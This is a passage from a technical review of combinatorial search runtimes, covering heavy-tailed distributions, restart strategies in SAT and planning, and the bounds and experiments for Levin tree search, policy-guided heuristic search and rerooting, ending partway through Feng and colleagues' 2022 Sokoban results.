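In the published version of the paper, Gomes and colleagues make a weaker claim and thank Hoos for suggestions and discussions. They write that the left-hand tails they found do not qualify as heavy, but conjecture that very hard instances may have heavy left-hand tails.

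Hoos also ran the randomised Satz solver at least 250 times per instance, letting every run finish. On the logistics instance, the failure rate eventually fell faster than a power law, which counts against a true heavy right tail. Hoos suspected that the earlier experiments had used a different amount of randomisation and covered too small a range of runtimes. The distribution also had several peaks with flat stretches between them, one of which covered about three orders of magnitude in runtime. During a flat stretch, further search solves almost no additional runs, which is a good reason to restart even if no part of the distribution follows a power law. The invented left heavy-tailed level also has a flat stretch, between 2,000 and 300,000 expansions.

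### Random 3-SAT: rare runs in linear time

These experiments covered individual instances, so they could not show how the frequency of short runs changes as problems grow. The physicists Cocco and Monasson studied that question for random 3-SAT in *Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions* (2002). Each instance has *N* variables and a set of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its three variables to have a given value.

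Above about 4.3 clauses per variable, almost no large instance has a solution. Below that, almost all do, but they aren't all easy to solve. Cocco and Monasson used a backtracking solver that always works on one of the shortest remaining clauses. It takes linear time below about 3.0 clauses per variable, and typically exponential time between 3.0 and 4.3. They focused on 3.5 clauses per variable, with sizes from 100 variables (400,000 instances) to 400 (5,000 instances), and measured each run by the number of nodes in its search tree.

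The costs fell into two groups. Most runs belonged to a broad group whose cost grew exponentially with *N*. A smaller group took only about 0.2 to 0.25 nodes per variable, and its share of runs shrank exponentially. The measured rates were

$$\text{typical cost} \approx 2^{0.035N}, \qquad P(\text{cost} \le N) \approx 2^{-0.011N}.$$

A user who stops each run after *N* nodes therefore needs about 2<sup>0.011*N*</sup> runs, at a total cost of about

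$$N \cdot 2^{0.011N}.$$

For *N* = 1,000, a typical run takes about 34 billion (2<sup>35</sup>) nodes. About one run in 2,048 (2<sup>11</sup>) finishes within 1,000 nodes, so restarting after every 1,000 nodes reduces the expected total to about two million.

| Variables | Typical single run | Chance of a short run | Cost with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 190,000 | 1 in 45 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1 in 2,048 | 2.0 million |
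| 2,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 in 4.2 million | 8.4 billion |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so the table shows how the costs grow rather than exact node counts. Cocco and Monasson report in *Exponentially hard problems are sometimes polynomial*, a shorter account of the same work, that the solver took about a day on instances with 500 variables without restarts. With restarts, it solved instances with 1,000 variables in 15 minutes on the same computer.

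Most of these measurements come from one run on each of many instances, so Cocco and Monasson also made 20,000 runs on each of five instances with 300 variables, randomly relabelling the variables and clauses between runs. The distribution for each instance resembled the distribution across instances. They also found that the number of restarts needed on instances of up to 1,000 variables grew as 2<sup>0.0115*N*</sup>, which agrees with the rate for short runs within the margin of error.

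The short runs are those that get through the middle of the search without hitting a contradiction. As the solver sets variables, some clauses shrink to a single variable, whose value is then forced. A contradiction occurs when two such clauses force opposite values on the same variable. At 3.5 clauses per variable, forced values begin to pile up once the solver has set about 31% of the variables and stop piling up at about 75%. Nearly every run hits a contradiction in between and then backtracks for an exponentially long time. With 1,000 variables, this stretch covers about 440 of them, so an average risk of 1.7% per variable is enough to reduce the chance of getting through to about one in 2,000.

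Cocco and Monasson used the solver's rules to calculate the chance of getting through and obtained a rate of 0.0098, compared with the measured 0.011 ± 0.001. They did not prove the calculation's assumptions about large instances, but its results agreed with measurements across the whole range from 3.0 to 4.3 clauses per variable. The calculation applies to a simple solver on random formulas, and they left open whether the full analysis could be extended to stronger solvers such as Satz.

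### Two sources of rare short runs

In *Boosting search by rare events*, Montanari and Zecchina asked what must happen for a short run to succeed. They studied vertex cover, in which the solver must mark a limited number of vertices in a graph so that every edge has at least one marked end. After deciding some of the vertices, the solver has usually made mistakes that prevent it from completing the cover with its remaining marks. It may then need an exponentially long search to discover this and backtrack.

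A run can escape this in two ways. The remaining graph may happen to be solvable even though most graphs with the same number of edges and marks are not. Alternatively, the solver's random choices may have left an unusual number of edges or marks, making the remaining problem easier than usual. Montanari and Zecchina credit Cocco and Monasson with pointing out the second possibility.

Both events are exponentially unlikely, but a longer cutoff can make success more likely, because the solver then has time to correct some mistakes. Let the cutoff be *e*<sup>*Nτ*</sup> steps, and let *e*<sup>−*Nr*(*τ*)</sup> be the chance that a run succeeds within it. The total cost with restarts is then about

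$$e^{N[\tau + r(\tau)]}.$$

Here *r*(*τ*) measures how unlikely the two kinds of luck are together, for the most likely combination that keeps the search within the cutoff. Raising *τ* from 0 to 0.01 with *N* = 1,000 makes each failed run about 22,000 times longer, so the increase is worthwhile only if it makes success more than 22,000 times as likely.

For vertex cover, Montanari and Zecchina found that *τ* = 0 is best, so the cutoff should grow more slowly than exponentially. Cocco and Monasson's cutoff of *N* nodes meets this condition. Montanari and Zecchina expected other problems to need exponentially long cutoffs. Their restart experiments used graphs of 30 to 120 vertices, with larger ones for the shortest cutoffs, and they warned that the small sizes affected the results.

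### Exponentially and polynomially rare success

Restarts made random 3-SAT much cheaper, but the cost remained exponential. Whether restarts can do better depends on how quickly the chance of a short run falls as instances grow. If the cutoff is *n*<sup>*a*</sup> for instances of size *n*, and *q* is the chance of success within it, then

$$\frac{n^a}{q} = \begin{cases} n^a\,2^{\zeta n} & \text{if } q = 2^{-\zeta n}, \\ n^{a+b} & \text{if } q = n^{-b}. \end{cases}$$

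Search with restarts takes polynomial expected time if the chance that a short run succeeds is only polynomially small, even when a single run without restarts almost always takes exponential time. It still takes exponential time if that chance is exponentially small.

The next table compares Cocco and Monasson's rate with an invented polynomial rate of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>.

| Size *n* | Runs needed if *q* = 2<sup>−0.011*n*</sup> | Runs needed if *q* = 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> |
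|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45 | 250,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,048 | 1 million |
| 2,000 | 4.2 million | 4 million |
| 4,000 | 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 16 million |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 100 million |

The exponentially small chance is the larger of the two up to a size of nearly 2,000. An experimenter therefore can't tell which kind of rarity is present from the success rate at one size, and would have to measure how the rate changes over a range of sizes on otherwise comparable instances.

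A run's chance of success, *q*, often depends mainly on the number of risky choices. If a run has to get *k* choices right and each succeeds with probability *p*, then *q* = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. In random 3-SAT, the stretch of risky choices grows in proportion to *N*, so *q* is exponentially small. If *k* grows only with the logarithm of the size, *q* is polynomially small. For example, *p* = 1/2 and *k* = 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n* give *q* = 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>. Small backdoors give restarts a polynomially small chance of success, and Feng and colleagues assume the same for the critical decisions in Sokoban.

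### Local minima in greedy best-first search

All of this work concerned backtracking. In 2018, Cohen and Beck extended the study of runtimes to greedy best-first search, using hand-designed estimates of distance instead of learned ones. Their main estimate came from a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything. In NoMystery, the delivery problem with limited fuel, they could control the difficulty by changing *C*, the ratio of the fuel the trucks have to the minimum they need. At *C* = 1, the trucks have no fuel to spare.

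They made 1,000 randomised runs on one instance at each fuel level. At *C* = 1, nearly all runs were long and there was no heavy tail. At *C* = 3, most runs were short, but a few were longer than the longest run at *C* = 1. A power law fitted to the longest 20% of runs gave *α* ≈ 0.82, which implies an infinite mean. At *C* = 5, nearly all runs were short and the tail became lighter again. They found similar right tails in other planning problems, with *α* ≈ 0.62 for robots collecting rock samples and images and *α* ≈ 0.92 for scheduling aircraft maintenance. A problem about rearranging parked cars also had unusually long runs, but they did not follow a power law.

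These results match those for constraint problems. With barely enough fuel, most routes fail, so nearly every run has to search for a long time. With more fuel, most routes work, but one mistake can still lead the search into a large region without a solution.

Cohen and Beck measured these regions in a second study, *Local Minima, Heavy Tails, and Search Effort for GBFS*. They define a *local minimum* as the states that the search expands between two consecutive states on the path it eventually finds. Its depth is the estimate *h* of the second path state minus the lowest estimate in the region. If the second path state has an estimate of 9 and the lowest estimate in the region is 2, the depth is 7. Greedy search has to expand every state it can reach with an estimate below 9 before it continues along the path.

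The number of expansions in a local minimum grew exponentially with its depth. More surprisingly, the depth of the single deepest local minimum correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number of expansions in the whole run, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.98 across the six kinds of problem tested. This shows that one bad region, rather than many small mistakes, usually accounts for a long run. It doesn't provide a way to forecast long runs, because the depth could be measured only after the search had found a solution.

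The table gives the deepest local minimum per run, for repeated runs on one instance of each kind.

| Problem | Tightly constrained: median | Maximum | Relaxed: median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMystery | 10 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Robots collecting samples | 21 | 22 | 7 | 23 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 12 | 16 | 0 | 11 |
| FreeCell (card game) | 22 | 33 | 7 | 27 |

On the relaxed instances, a typical run meets only shallow minima, but an unlucky one can meet a minimum about as deep as any on the tightly constrained instance. Restarts should help in that case, and they did when Cohen and Beck tested them. They restarted the search after 16 moves to a state with a higher estimate than the previous one, and multiplied this limit by 1.5 after each failure. On the relaxed NoMystery instance, no search needed more than five restarts, and the deepest minimum in any successful final run was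 5 instead of 12.

At *C* = 1, restarts made the search slower. Nearly every run hit a deep local minimum, so a fresh run was likely to hit another, and each restart discarded the work already done. Searches on the tightly constrained NoMystery instance needed up to 18 restarts. If short successful runs had been common enough, the restart schedule would have found them and saved time. So an instance can be hard for nearly every run without having a left tail that a user can exploit.

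Cohen and Beck also tried occasionally expanding a randomly chosen waiting state instead of the one with the lowest estimate. This worked better than restarts on the most constrained problems, but restarts tended to work better on the relaxed ones. Combining the two methods did at least as well as either alone in the cases they show.

### Priority and the 2022 claim

In 1998, Gomes and Selman had written about heavy tails to the left of the median and recommended short runs with restarts to exploit them. In 2022, Feng, Gomes and Selman concluded that left heavy tails "have not been observed in combinatorial search before." Their paper cites both the 1998 and the 2000 work, but discusses them in connection with randomisation and right heavy tails.

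Cocco and Monasson's results also resemble the later pattern. Their rates imply that at 600 variables, a typical run takes about two million nodes, and the chance of finishing within 600 nodes is about 1%. An experimenter who stopped every run at 300,000 nodes would probably see mostly failures, with an occasional very short success.

The 2022 claim is still defensible. The published 2000 paper expressly did not call its left-hand tails heavy, and Hoos had shown that the power-law definition could not distinguish them from ordinary distributions. In random 3-SAT, the chance of a short run is exponentially small, whereas Feng and colleagues' theory of left heavy tails concerns cases where restarts take polynomial time. They also stated a practical rule and applied it to many instances, while the earlier evidence on structured problems came from a handful of instances.

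But the 2022 rule differs from the standard that the older tails failed to meet. It requires more than 90% of runs to fail within the limit and doesn't test for a power law or polynomial growth. The 16-team timetable would meet that requirement with a limit of 100,000 backtracks, where 94% of runs failed, but not with a limit of a million, where 61% failed.

Feng and colleagues were probably the first to measure left heavy tails systematically, and the first to report them in best-first search guided by a neural network. Their statement about combinatorial search as a whole is too broad, because researchers had already observed rare short runs on hard instances, explained them in at least one family of problems, and used restarts to exploit them.

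## 2018 to 2026: search guided by a learned policy, and bounds on its effort

The greedy search that Cohen and Beck studied can expand any number of nodes in a local minimum before it finds a solution. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) proved in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* that Levin tree search, which uses a policy to order the search instead, has a limit on expansions that depends only on the solution's length and the probability the policy gives it. They named it after a 1973 method by Leonid Levin that weighs probability against computation time.

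### Levin tree search

A node here is a sequence of actions from the start, so two routes to the same state are two nodes. Let *d*(*n*) be the number of actions in node *n*, and let *π*(*n*) be the product of the probabilities that the policy gives them. Levin tree search is best-first search with the score

$$\frac{d(n)}{\pi(n)}.$$

The depth in the score is necessary. Suppose a search always expanded the most probable node, and the first action led with probability 1/2 into an endless corridor with one action available at each step. Every node in the corridor would have probability 1/2, so the search would never reach a solution with probability 1/4. Levin tree search gives the corridor node at depth *k* a score of 2*k* and a solution at depth two with probability 1/4 a score of 8, so it expands at most four corridor nodes before that solution.

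The proof of the bound is short. Let *n*\* be a solution with score *c* = *d*(*n*\*)/*π*(*n*\*). Scores rise along every path, because the depth grows and the probability cannot. So every node that the search expands up to and including *n*\* has a score of at most *c*. These nodes form a tree, and each of them lies on the path to at least one of its leaves. The path to a leaf *n* has *d*(*n*) nodes besides the start, so the number of expansions *N* satisfies

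$$N \le 1 + \sum_{\text{leaves}} d(n) \le 1 + c \sum_{\text{leaves}} \pi(n) \le 1 + c = 1 + \frac{d(n^*)}{\pi(n^*)}.$$

The second step holds because a score of at most *c* means that *d*(*n*) ≤ *cπ*(*n*). The third holds because each node's probability is split among its children, so the leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1. This version appears in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023). The 2018 paper counts the start node as a step, which makes almost no difference.

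Duplicate detection does not affect the bound if the policy depends only on the current state and the search discards a node only when it has already expanded another node with the same state and at least as high a probability.

### The cost of one confident mistake

The table shows how the bound for a 100-step solution depends on the probabilities of the correct actions (leaving out the extra 1).

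| Probabilities of the correct actions | *π* | Bound *d*/*π* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 at every step | 0.366 | 273 |
| 0.25 at one step, 0.99 at the rest | 0.092 | 1,082 |
| 0.001 at one step, 0.99 at the rest | 0.00037 | 270,000 |
| 0.001 at two steps, 0.99 at the rest | 0.00000037 | 268 million |

If the network gives each of four directions a probability of 0.25 at one step, the bound becomes about four times larger. If it instead puts nearly all the probability on a wrong action and leaves only 0.001 for the correct one, the bound becomes 990 times larger, even though the other 99 predictions are unchanged and the average probability of the correct action falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. A second mistake of the same size multiplies the bound by 990 again. Feng and colleagues also use a few decisions of this kind to explain left heavy tails.

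The search may need far fewer expansions than the upper bound allows. In 2023, Orseau and colleagues also proved a lower bound for a search that discards no duplicates. If there are four actions and the leaves of the search tree have an average depth of 99, the example with one mistake has at least 900 nodes that score no higher than the solution, far below the upper bound of 270,000.

Part of this gap arises because the proof counts a node again for every leaf below it. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) avoids this double counting with a different score, the sum of 1/*π* over all the nodes on the path. The bound is then about 171,000 expansions if the mistake is at the first step and 2,900 if it is at the last, because an early mistake also lowers the probability of every later node on the solution path.

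Mixing the policy with a uniform one can limit the damage. In their 2018 experiments, Orseau and colleagues multiplied the network's probabilities by 0.99 and added 0.0025 to each of the four actions, so that no action's probability could fall below 0.0025. In the 100-step example, this raises the bound from 273 to 579 when there is no mistake, but lowers it from 270,000 to 163,000 when there is one. If the mistake leaves the correct action with a probability of only one in a million, the bound falls much further, from 270 million to 227,000.

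Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 computer-generated Sokoban levels with four boxes each. It solved all of them in a total of 6.6 million expansions, but two levels accounted for 3.9 million of these. LAMA, a conventional planner with hand-designed estimates, needed 3.2 million, although it expanded more nodes than Levin tree search on most levels. Adding the 1% of noise reduced Levin tree search's total to 5.0 million, because it expanded fewer nodes on the hardest levels, though more on the easier ones. They suggest that the policy was poor on hard levels because it had learned only from the easiest 65% of levels, which it could solve during training without search.

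### Systematic search or repeated sampling

The same paper describes a second algorithm, which samples one action at a time from the policy and starts again if it reaches a depth limit without finding a goal. The algorithm is a restart strategy with the depth limit as its cutoff, and it keeps no waiting list. If *q* is the total probability of all solutions within depth *d*, sampling to that depth takes at most *d*/*q* steps on average.

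Since the right depth is usually unknown, LubyTS, as they call the algorithm, varies the limit in the order 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on, a simpler relative of the universal restart sequence. Its expected cost is at most

$$\min_d \left[ d + \frac{d}{q_d}\left(\log_2 \frac{d}{q_d} + 6.1\right) \right],$$

where *q*<sub>*d*</sub> is the total probability of the solutions within depth *d*.

The bound for Levin tree search depends on the probability of a single solution, whereas the bound for sampling depends on the total probability of all solutions. Consider a tree with two equally likely actions at every step. If there is one solution, at depth 20, Levin tree search expands at most about two million nodes, while sampling to depth 20 takes about 21 million steps on average. If half of the nodes at depth 20 are solutions, Levin tree search must still expand about a million shallower nodes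 first. On average, sampling then needs two attempts, or 40 steps, and LubyTS needs fewer than 500 steps without knowing the depth.

Sampling also needs very little memory, since it stores only the current path. But it cannot detect when two action sequences lead to the same state, which is common in Sokoban.

On the 1,000 Sokoban levels, one sample per level solved 669, a hundred samples solved 866, and two hundred solved 881. If every level had the same 67% chance of success per sample, five samples would have left only about four levels unsolved, but 119 remained after two hundred. A level with even a 1% chance per sample would have had an 87% chance of being solved by then, so most of those 119 probably had a lower chance than that. Levin tree search solved all 1,000 levels with the same network.

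### Adding a distance estimate

*d*/*π* depends only on the path so far, and contains no estimate of how much remains. In 2021, Orseau and Lelis added one in policy-guided heuristic search (PHS), which uses the score

$$\varphi(n) = \eta(n)\,\frac{g(n)}{\pi(n)},$$

where *g* is the depth when every expansion costs the same. The factor *η*, which is at least 1, estimates how much *g*/*π* will grow before the path reaches a solution. They propose two ways to calculate it from an estimated distance *h*:

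$$\text{PHS}_h:\ \frac{g+h}{\pi}, \qquad \text{PHS*}:\ \frac{g+h}{\pi^{\,1+h/g}}.$$

PHS<sub>*h*</sub> accounts for the remaining steps but not for how much they will lower the path's probability. PHS\* estimates that drop by assuming that the remaining steps will have the same average probability as the steps so far. For example, suppose node A has depth 10, probability 0.5 and an estimated 10 steps left, while node B has depth 15, probability 0.3 and an estimated 3 steps left.

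| Score | Node A | Node B | Expanded first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search | 20 | 50 | A |
| PHS<sub>*h*</sub> | 40 | 60 | A |
| PHS\* | 80 | 76 | B |

The bound for PHS depends on the quality of both the policy and the estimate:

$$N \le \frac{g(n^*)}{\pi(n^*)}\;\eta^+(n^*) \sum_{\text{leaves}} \frac{\pi(n)}{\eta^+(n)}.$$

Here *η*<sup>+</sup> is *η*, raised where necessary so that scores never fall along a path. If *η*<sup>+</sup> is 1 at the solution and 10 at all other leaves, the bound is about a tenth of the one for Levin tree search. If the estimates are misleading, with 10 at the solution and 1 at all other leaves, the bound is up to ten times larger than the one for Levin tree search.

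Orseau and Lelis proved that if *h* never overestimates the remaining distance, the bound for PHS<sub>*h*</sub> is at least as good as the bound without an estimate. A learned *h* can overestimate, so this guarantee may not apply, and PHS\* lacks it even when *h* is accurate. Both bounds still have *π*(*n*\*) in the denominator, so a confident mistake by the policy makes them 990 times larger unless the distance estimates compensate.

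They trained each method for seven days and tested it on 1,000 instances of each of three puzzles. In The Witness, the player draws a path that separates coloured cells. Weighted A\* here multiplies *h* by 1.5. The table gives average expansions on solved instances, with the number solved in brackets if it was below 1,000.

| Puzzle | Levin tree search | PHS<sub>*h*</sub> | PHS\* | Weighted A\* |
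|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 2,640 | 2,130 | 1,522 | 3,729 |
| The Witness | 520 | 408 | 782 | 18,345 (999) |
| 24-tile sliding puzzle | 39,006 (9) | 58,692 (4) | 2,867 | 1,990 |

PHS\* was the only policy-guided method to solve all the sliding puzzles. Levin tree search seems to have failed there because it did not learn a good policy. In 2023, Orseau and colleagues replaced the neural network with a simpler model that combines predictions from many small patterns on the board, and trained it to minimise the sum of *d*/*π* over solved instances. For this model, unlike a neural network, the sum is a convex function of the parameters, so training can find the best parameters for a given set of solutions. With this model, Levin tree search solved every test instance of the sliding puzzle in a fraction of a second.

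### Rerooting

Orseau and Lelis also proved that the bound for Levin tree search is close to the best possible in the worst case. For any policy and any search algorithm, there is some tree on which the algorithm needs almost *d*/*π* expansions. Doing better requires extra information about where to search.

√LTS (pronounced "root-LTS"), which Orseau and colleagues introduced in December 2024, uses such information to divide a long search into shorter ones. It behaves as if a separate Levin tree search began at every node it visits. A function called the *rerooter* gives each of these nodes a weight, and the searches share the expansions in proportion to these weights. In practice, √LTS runs a single best-first search. A node's score is the lowest value of *C*/*w* over its ancestors, where *w* is the ancestor's weight and *C* is the cost of reaching the node from that ancestor.

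Suppose that the solution path consists of several segments, and that the node at the start of segment *i* has weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. Let *W* be the total weight of all the nodes visited before the solution. The number of expansions is then at most

$$1 + \max_i \frac{W}{w_i}\,C_i, \qquad C_i = \sum_{n \text{ in segment } i} \frac{1}{\pi(n \mid \text{start of segment } i)}.$$

This bound holds for every way of dividing the path, so the lowest bound that any division gives also holds, even if that division isn't known in advance. Each *C*<sub>*i*</sub> contains only the probabilities within segment *i*, and the bound depends on the largest *C*<sub>*i*</sub> instead of the product of them all.

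If the two mistakes in the 100-step solution fall at steps 25 and 75, the tighter version of the bound is about 62 million expansions without rerooting. Dividing the path at step 50 leaves one mistake in each half, and each half then needs at most about 38,000 expansions. If the start node and the node at step 50 each have a tenth of the total weight, the whole search needs at most about 380,000. The effects of two mistakes in the same segment would still multiply, and even a single mistake still makes its segment require many expansions.

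The speedup depends on the rerooter. If every node has the same weight, *W*/*w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of nodes visited, and the bound is useless. In the example, rerooting improves the bound only if each of the two nodes holds more than about 1/1,600 of the total weight. The rerooter therefore has to give more weight to nodes that mark progress, such as one where a box reaches a goal cell.

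Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with a binary tree of depth 100 that has one solution and 1,000 marked nodes at depth 50. The solution lies below one of the marked nodes, with no indication of which one. Levin tree search visits about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> nodes in the worst case. If only the start and the marked nodes have weight, √LTS visits at most about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup>, even though 999 of the marks are misleading. That is still far too many to visit in practice, but no algorithm can do more than about four times better on trees of this kind.

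If there is no limit on the number of misleading marks, √LTS may never find the solution. To prevent this, Orseau and colleagues divide each new weight by the total weight so far. The bound then exceeds the one for Levin tree search by at most a logarithmic factor. If all the original weights are equal and the search takes a million expansions, that factor is about 15.

### Learned subgoals and learned rerooting

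The 2024 paper left open where the weights should come from. Tuero and colleagues' 2025 method breaks up long problems in another way. One network proposes several *subgoals*, which are states the search might try to reach next. A second network gives action probabilities for reaching each subgoal, and a third gives each subgoal a probability. If two subgoals have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and "up" has probability 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the combined probability of "up" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The result is an ordinary policy, so the bounds for Levin tree search and PHS\* apply unchanged. Unlike rerooting, the method does not divide the product *π*, so it can help only by producing a better policy.

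The method's main advantage is in training. The usual procedure runs the search on a set of instances, trains the networks on the solutions it finds, and repeats. If early searches almost never succeed, this gives the networks almost no training data. Tuero and colleagues also use the failed searches. They cluster the visited states according to how the moves connect them, pick states from neighbouring clusters, and train the networks to reach one from the other.

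The table shows how many of 10,000 hard training instances PHS\* solved within 16 hours. The player gathers materials and makes tools in CraftWorld, and collects diamonds and keys in BoulderDash. The third problem is a travelling-salesman tour on a grid.

| Problem | Without subgoals: solved | Expansions | With subgoals: solved | Expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CraftWorld | 54 | 325 million | 9,985 | 125 million |
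| BoulderDash | 19 | 591 million | 10,000 | 85 million |
| Travelling salesman | 0 | 981 million | 10,000 | 21 million |

Sokoban was the exception. PHS\* initially learned faster there without subgoals, which Tuero and colleagues attribute to clusters that did not correspond to useful stages of a solution. Subgoals still reduced average expansions on the Sokoban test levels from 1,523 to 808.

Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, applied similar clusters to rerooting. Their clustering rerooter gives a node a weight of one divided by the approximate size of its cluster, so the first nodes in a new region get high weights. Their distance rerooter uses

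$$w(n) = \exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{h(n)}{h(\text{start})}\right),$$

so a node has a higher weight if the value network estimates that it is closer to the goal. With *α* = 5, for example, the weight is 0.08 at half the initial distance and 0.61 at a tenth of it. A hybrid rerooter adds the two weights. They proved that its bound can use whichever rerooter is better for each segment, at the price of a factor of 2 if the total weights of the two are equal and more if they are unbalanced.

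The next table gives average expansions on held-out test instances. Every entry covers a complete test set except the one for Levin tree search on BoulderDash, where the search solved only 10 of the 100 instances.

| Problem | Levin tree search | PHS\* with subgoals | Clustering rerooter | Distance rerooter | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash | 195,451 | 360 | 131 | 92 | 93 |
| CraftWorld | 306,224 | 1,413 | 8,803 | 2,515 | 1,348 |
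| Sokoban | 1,914 | 1,631 | 2,579 | 2,627 | 1,736 |
| Travelling salesman | 217 | 46 | 84 | 55 | 56 |

These figures combine the effects of search and training, because each method trained its own networks. Levin tree search did not finish training on some problems, and its policies there were still poor. On Sokoban, where every method trained successfully, the hybrid was only 9% better than Levin tree search, and the other two rerooters were worse.

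Rerooting's advantage was clearest when Tuero and colleagues filled more of the BoulderDash grid with dirt, which is irrelevant to the task but greatly increases the number of states. With 30% dirt, PHS\* with subgoals solved 11 of the 10,000 training instances in 429 million expansions, while the distance rerooter solved 9,996 in 28 million. The subgoal method has to generate images of future states, and Tuero and colleagues think the dirt took up most of its capacity. With 50% dirt, the distance rerooter still solved 9,995 instances, but the clustering rerooter solved only 605.

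### What the bounds offer a user

The bound for Levin tree search holds for every policy, even when new instances don't resemble the training set. But a user can calculate *d*/*π* only after finding a solution, because the solution's length *d* and probability *π* are unknown until then. High average accuracy in training does not rule out the policy giving one step of the solution a probability of 0.001.

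A failed search provides some information about the policy. If Levin tree search has made *N* expansions without reaching a solution of length *d*, the policy must give that solution a probability *π* < *d*/(*N* − 1). After 300,000 expansions, for example, every solution of up to 500 steps has a probability below about 1/600. This conclusion is weak because a policy that gives each correct action a probability of 0.987 over 500 steps also has a *π* of about 1/700, so the user can't tell whether the policy makes one serious mistake or many slight ones.

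The bound also limits only the search effort and doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In Sokoban this is no drawback, because the program can check whether every box is on a goal cell. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, used Levin tree search to choose among a language model's reasoning steps, with the model's own probabilities as the policy. Their search stops at the first finished answer, and the bound applies whether or not that answer is correct. The search also considers only the few continuations it has sampled at each step, so the tree may not contain the correct answer. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it answered 70% of a set of logic questions correctly, compared with 49% for depth-first search.

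Repeating a failed search can help if the policy's outputs vary from run to run, as they do with dropout, because *π* then varies too. In the 100-step example with one mistake, an ordinary run gives the correct action a probability of 0.001, and the bound is 270,000 expansions. A run that gave it a probability of 0.5 would need at most about 540.

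## 2022: the Sokoban experiments that found left heavy tails

The bounds for policy-guided search don't specify how often lucky runs occur, so this has to be measured. Feng and colleagues measured it on human-designed Sokoban levels, using a network they had trained on a conventional solver's solutions.

### Levels and training data

They collected 10,871 levels from the Sokobano website, where many authors had published their designs over several decades. They argue that computer-generated levels are too regular to give a realistic picture of search. The levels they collected average 20.2 boxes on a board of 12.0 by 13.6 cells, whereas those Orseau and Lelis used had four boxes on a 10 by 10 board.

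The solver Sokolution ran for ten minutes on every level to produce solutions for training, and it failed on 2,609 levels. It then ran for up to two hours on each of 200 randomly chosen levels from those failures. The 137 levels it still could not solve became the hard set.

| Set | Levels | Result with Sokolution |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 7,435 | Solved within ten minutes |
| Test | 827 | Solved within ten minutes |
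| Hard | 137 | Not solved within two hours |

The paper reports 8,272 levels solved in ten minutes, but the training and test sets add up to 8,262. The smaller number is almost certainly right, because adding the 2,609 failures gives exactly 10,871.

Each solution of *n* moves gives *n* training examples, each consisting of a position, the next move in the solution and the number of moves left. Sokolution's solutions are not always the shortest, so some of these move counts are higher than the minimum.

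In earlier work, Feng and two colleagues had trained a network to choose between pushes, which requires the program to work out which boxes the player can reach. In the 2022 experiments, the network chooses between the player's four directions of movement. This requires less knowledge of the game but makes solutions three to four times as long. Most solutions contain hundreds or thousands of moves.

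### The network and its dropout

The network has 16 blocks with two layers of 128 filters each, followed by separate outputs for the policy and the distance. For an example with *v* moves left, training reduces

$$(\ln h - \ln v)^2 - \ln p + c\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

where *h* is the network's distance estimate, *p* is the probability it gives to the solution's next move, and the last term discourages large weights. Because of the logarithms, an estimate of 20 for a true distance of 10 counts as the same error as 2,000 for 1,000. The policy term is 0.1 if the correct move has a probability of 0.9, and 6.9 if it has a probability of 0.001.

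Programmers normally turn dropout off after training. Leaving it on during the search is called Monte Carlo dropout. Each of the two layers in a block drops each of its 128 input channels with 30% probability. Feng and colleagues tried several rates and found that 30% performed best.

The technique comes from research on measuring a network's uncertainty. Most subsets of channels should produce similar outputs in a familiar position, but the outputs may differ widely in an unfamiliar one. In an invented example, the probability of the correct move might stay between 0.85 and 0.95 in the familiar position and range from 0.02 to 0.6 in the unfamiliar one. The randomness would then mostly affect decisions where the network might be wrong, which are the ones that need to change in a new run.

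### A score that uses only the last action

Feng and colleagues combine both outputs in the score

$$f(n) = \frac{g(n) + h(n)}{p(n \mid \text{parent}(n))}.$$

PHS<sub>*h*</sub>, from the previous section, has the same numerator but divides by *π*, the product of the action probabilities along the path. The difference matters when a path contains one unlikely action. In this example, the path to node A has an action with probability 0.01 in the middle. All the other earlier actions on both paths have probability 0.95.

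| | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth *g* | 40 | 5 |
| Estimated distance *h* | 60 | 95 |
| Probability of the last action | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the whole path | 0.0013 | 0.041 |
| PHS<sub>*h*</sub> score | 78,000 | 2,460 |
| Score with the last action only | 111 | 2,000 |

PHS<sub>*h*</sub> expands B before A, and the new score reverses that order. The new score penalizes an unlikely action only at the node it leads to, so once the search has expanded that node, it ranks the successors without that penalty.

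But the new score has no bound like the one for Levin tree search. The proof of that bound requires the probabilities of the leaves to add up to at most 1. In a tree with two equally likely actions at every step, each of the 1,024 paths of length ten has a probability of 1/1,024, so the total is 1. The probabilities of their last actions are 1/2 each and add up to 512, which violates the condition.

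### How much the policy helped

Feng and colleagues used the same network to compare ten scores on the test set. The table gives the percentage of levels solved at three of their six expansion limits.

| Score | 1,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* (breadth-first search) | 0.3 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| *h* (greedy) | 4.2 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| *g* + *h* | 5.8 | 19.9 | 25.0 |
| 1/*p* (policy only) | 28.2 | 40.4 | 44.6 |
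| *h*/*p* | 31.7 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| PHS<sub>*h*</sub> | 15.7 | 26.3 | 31.4 |
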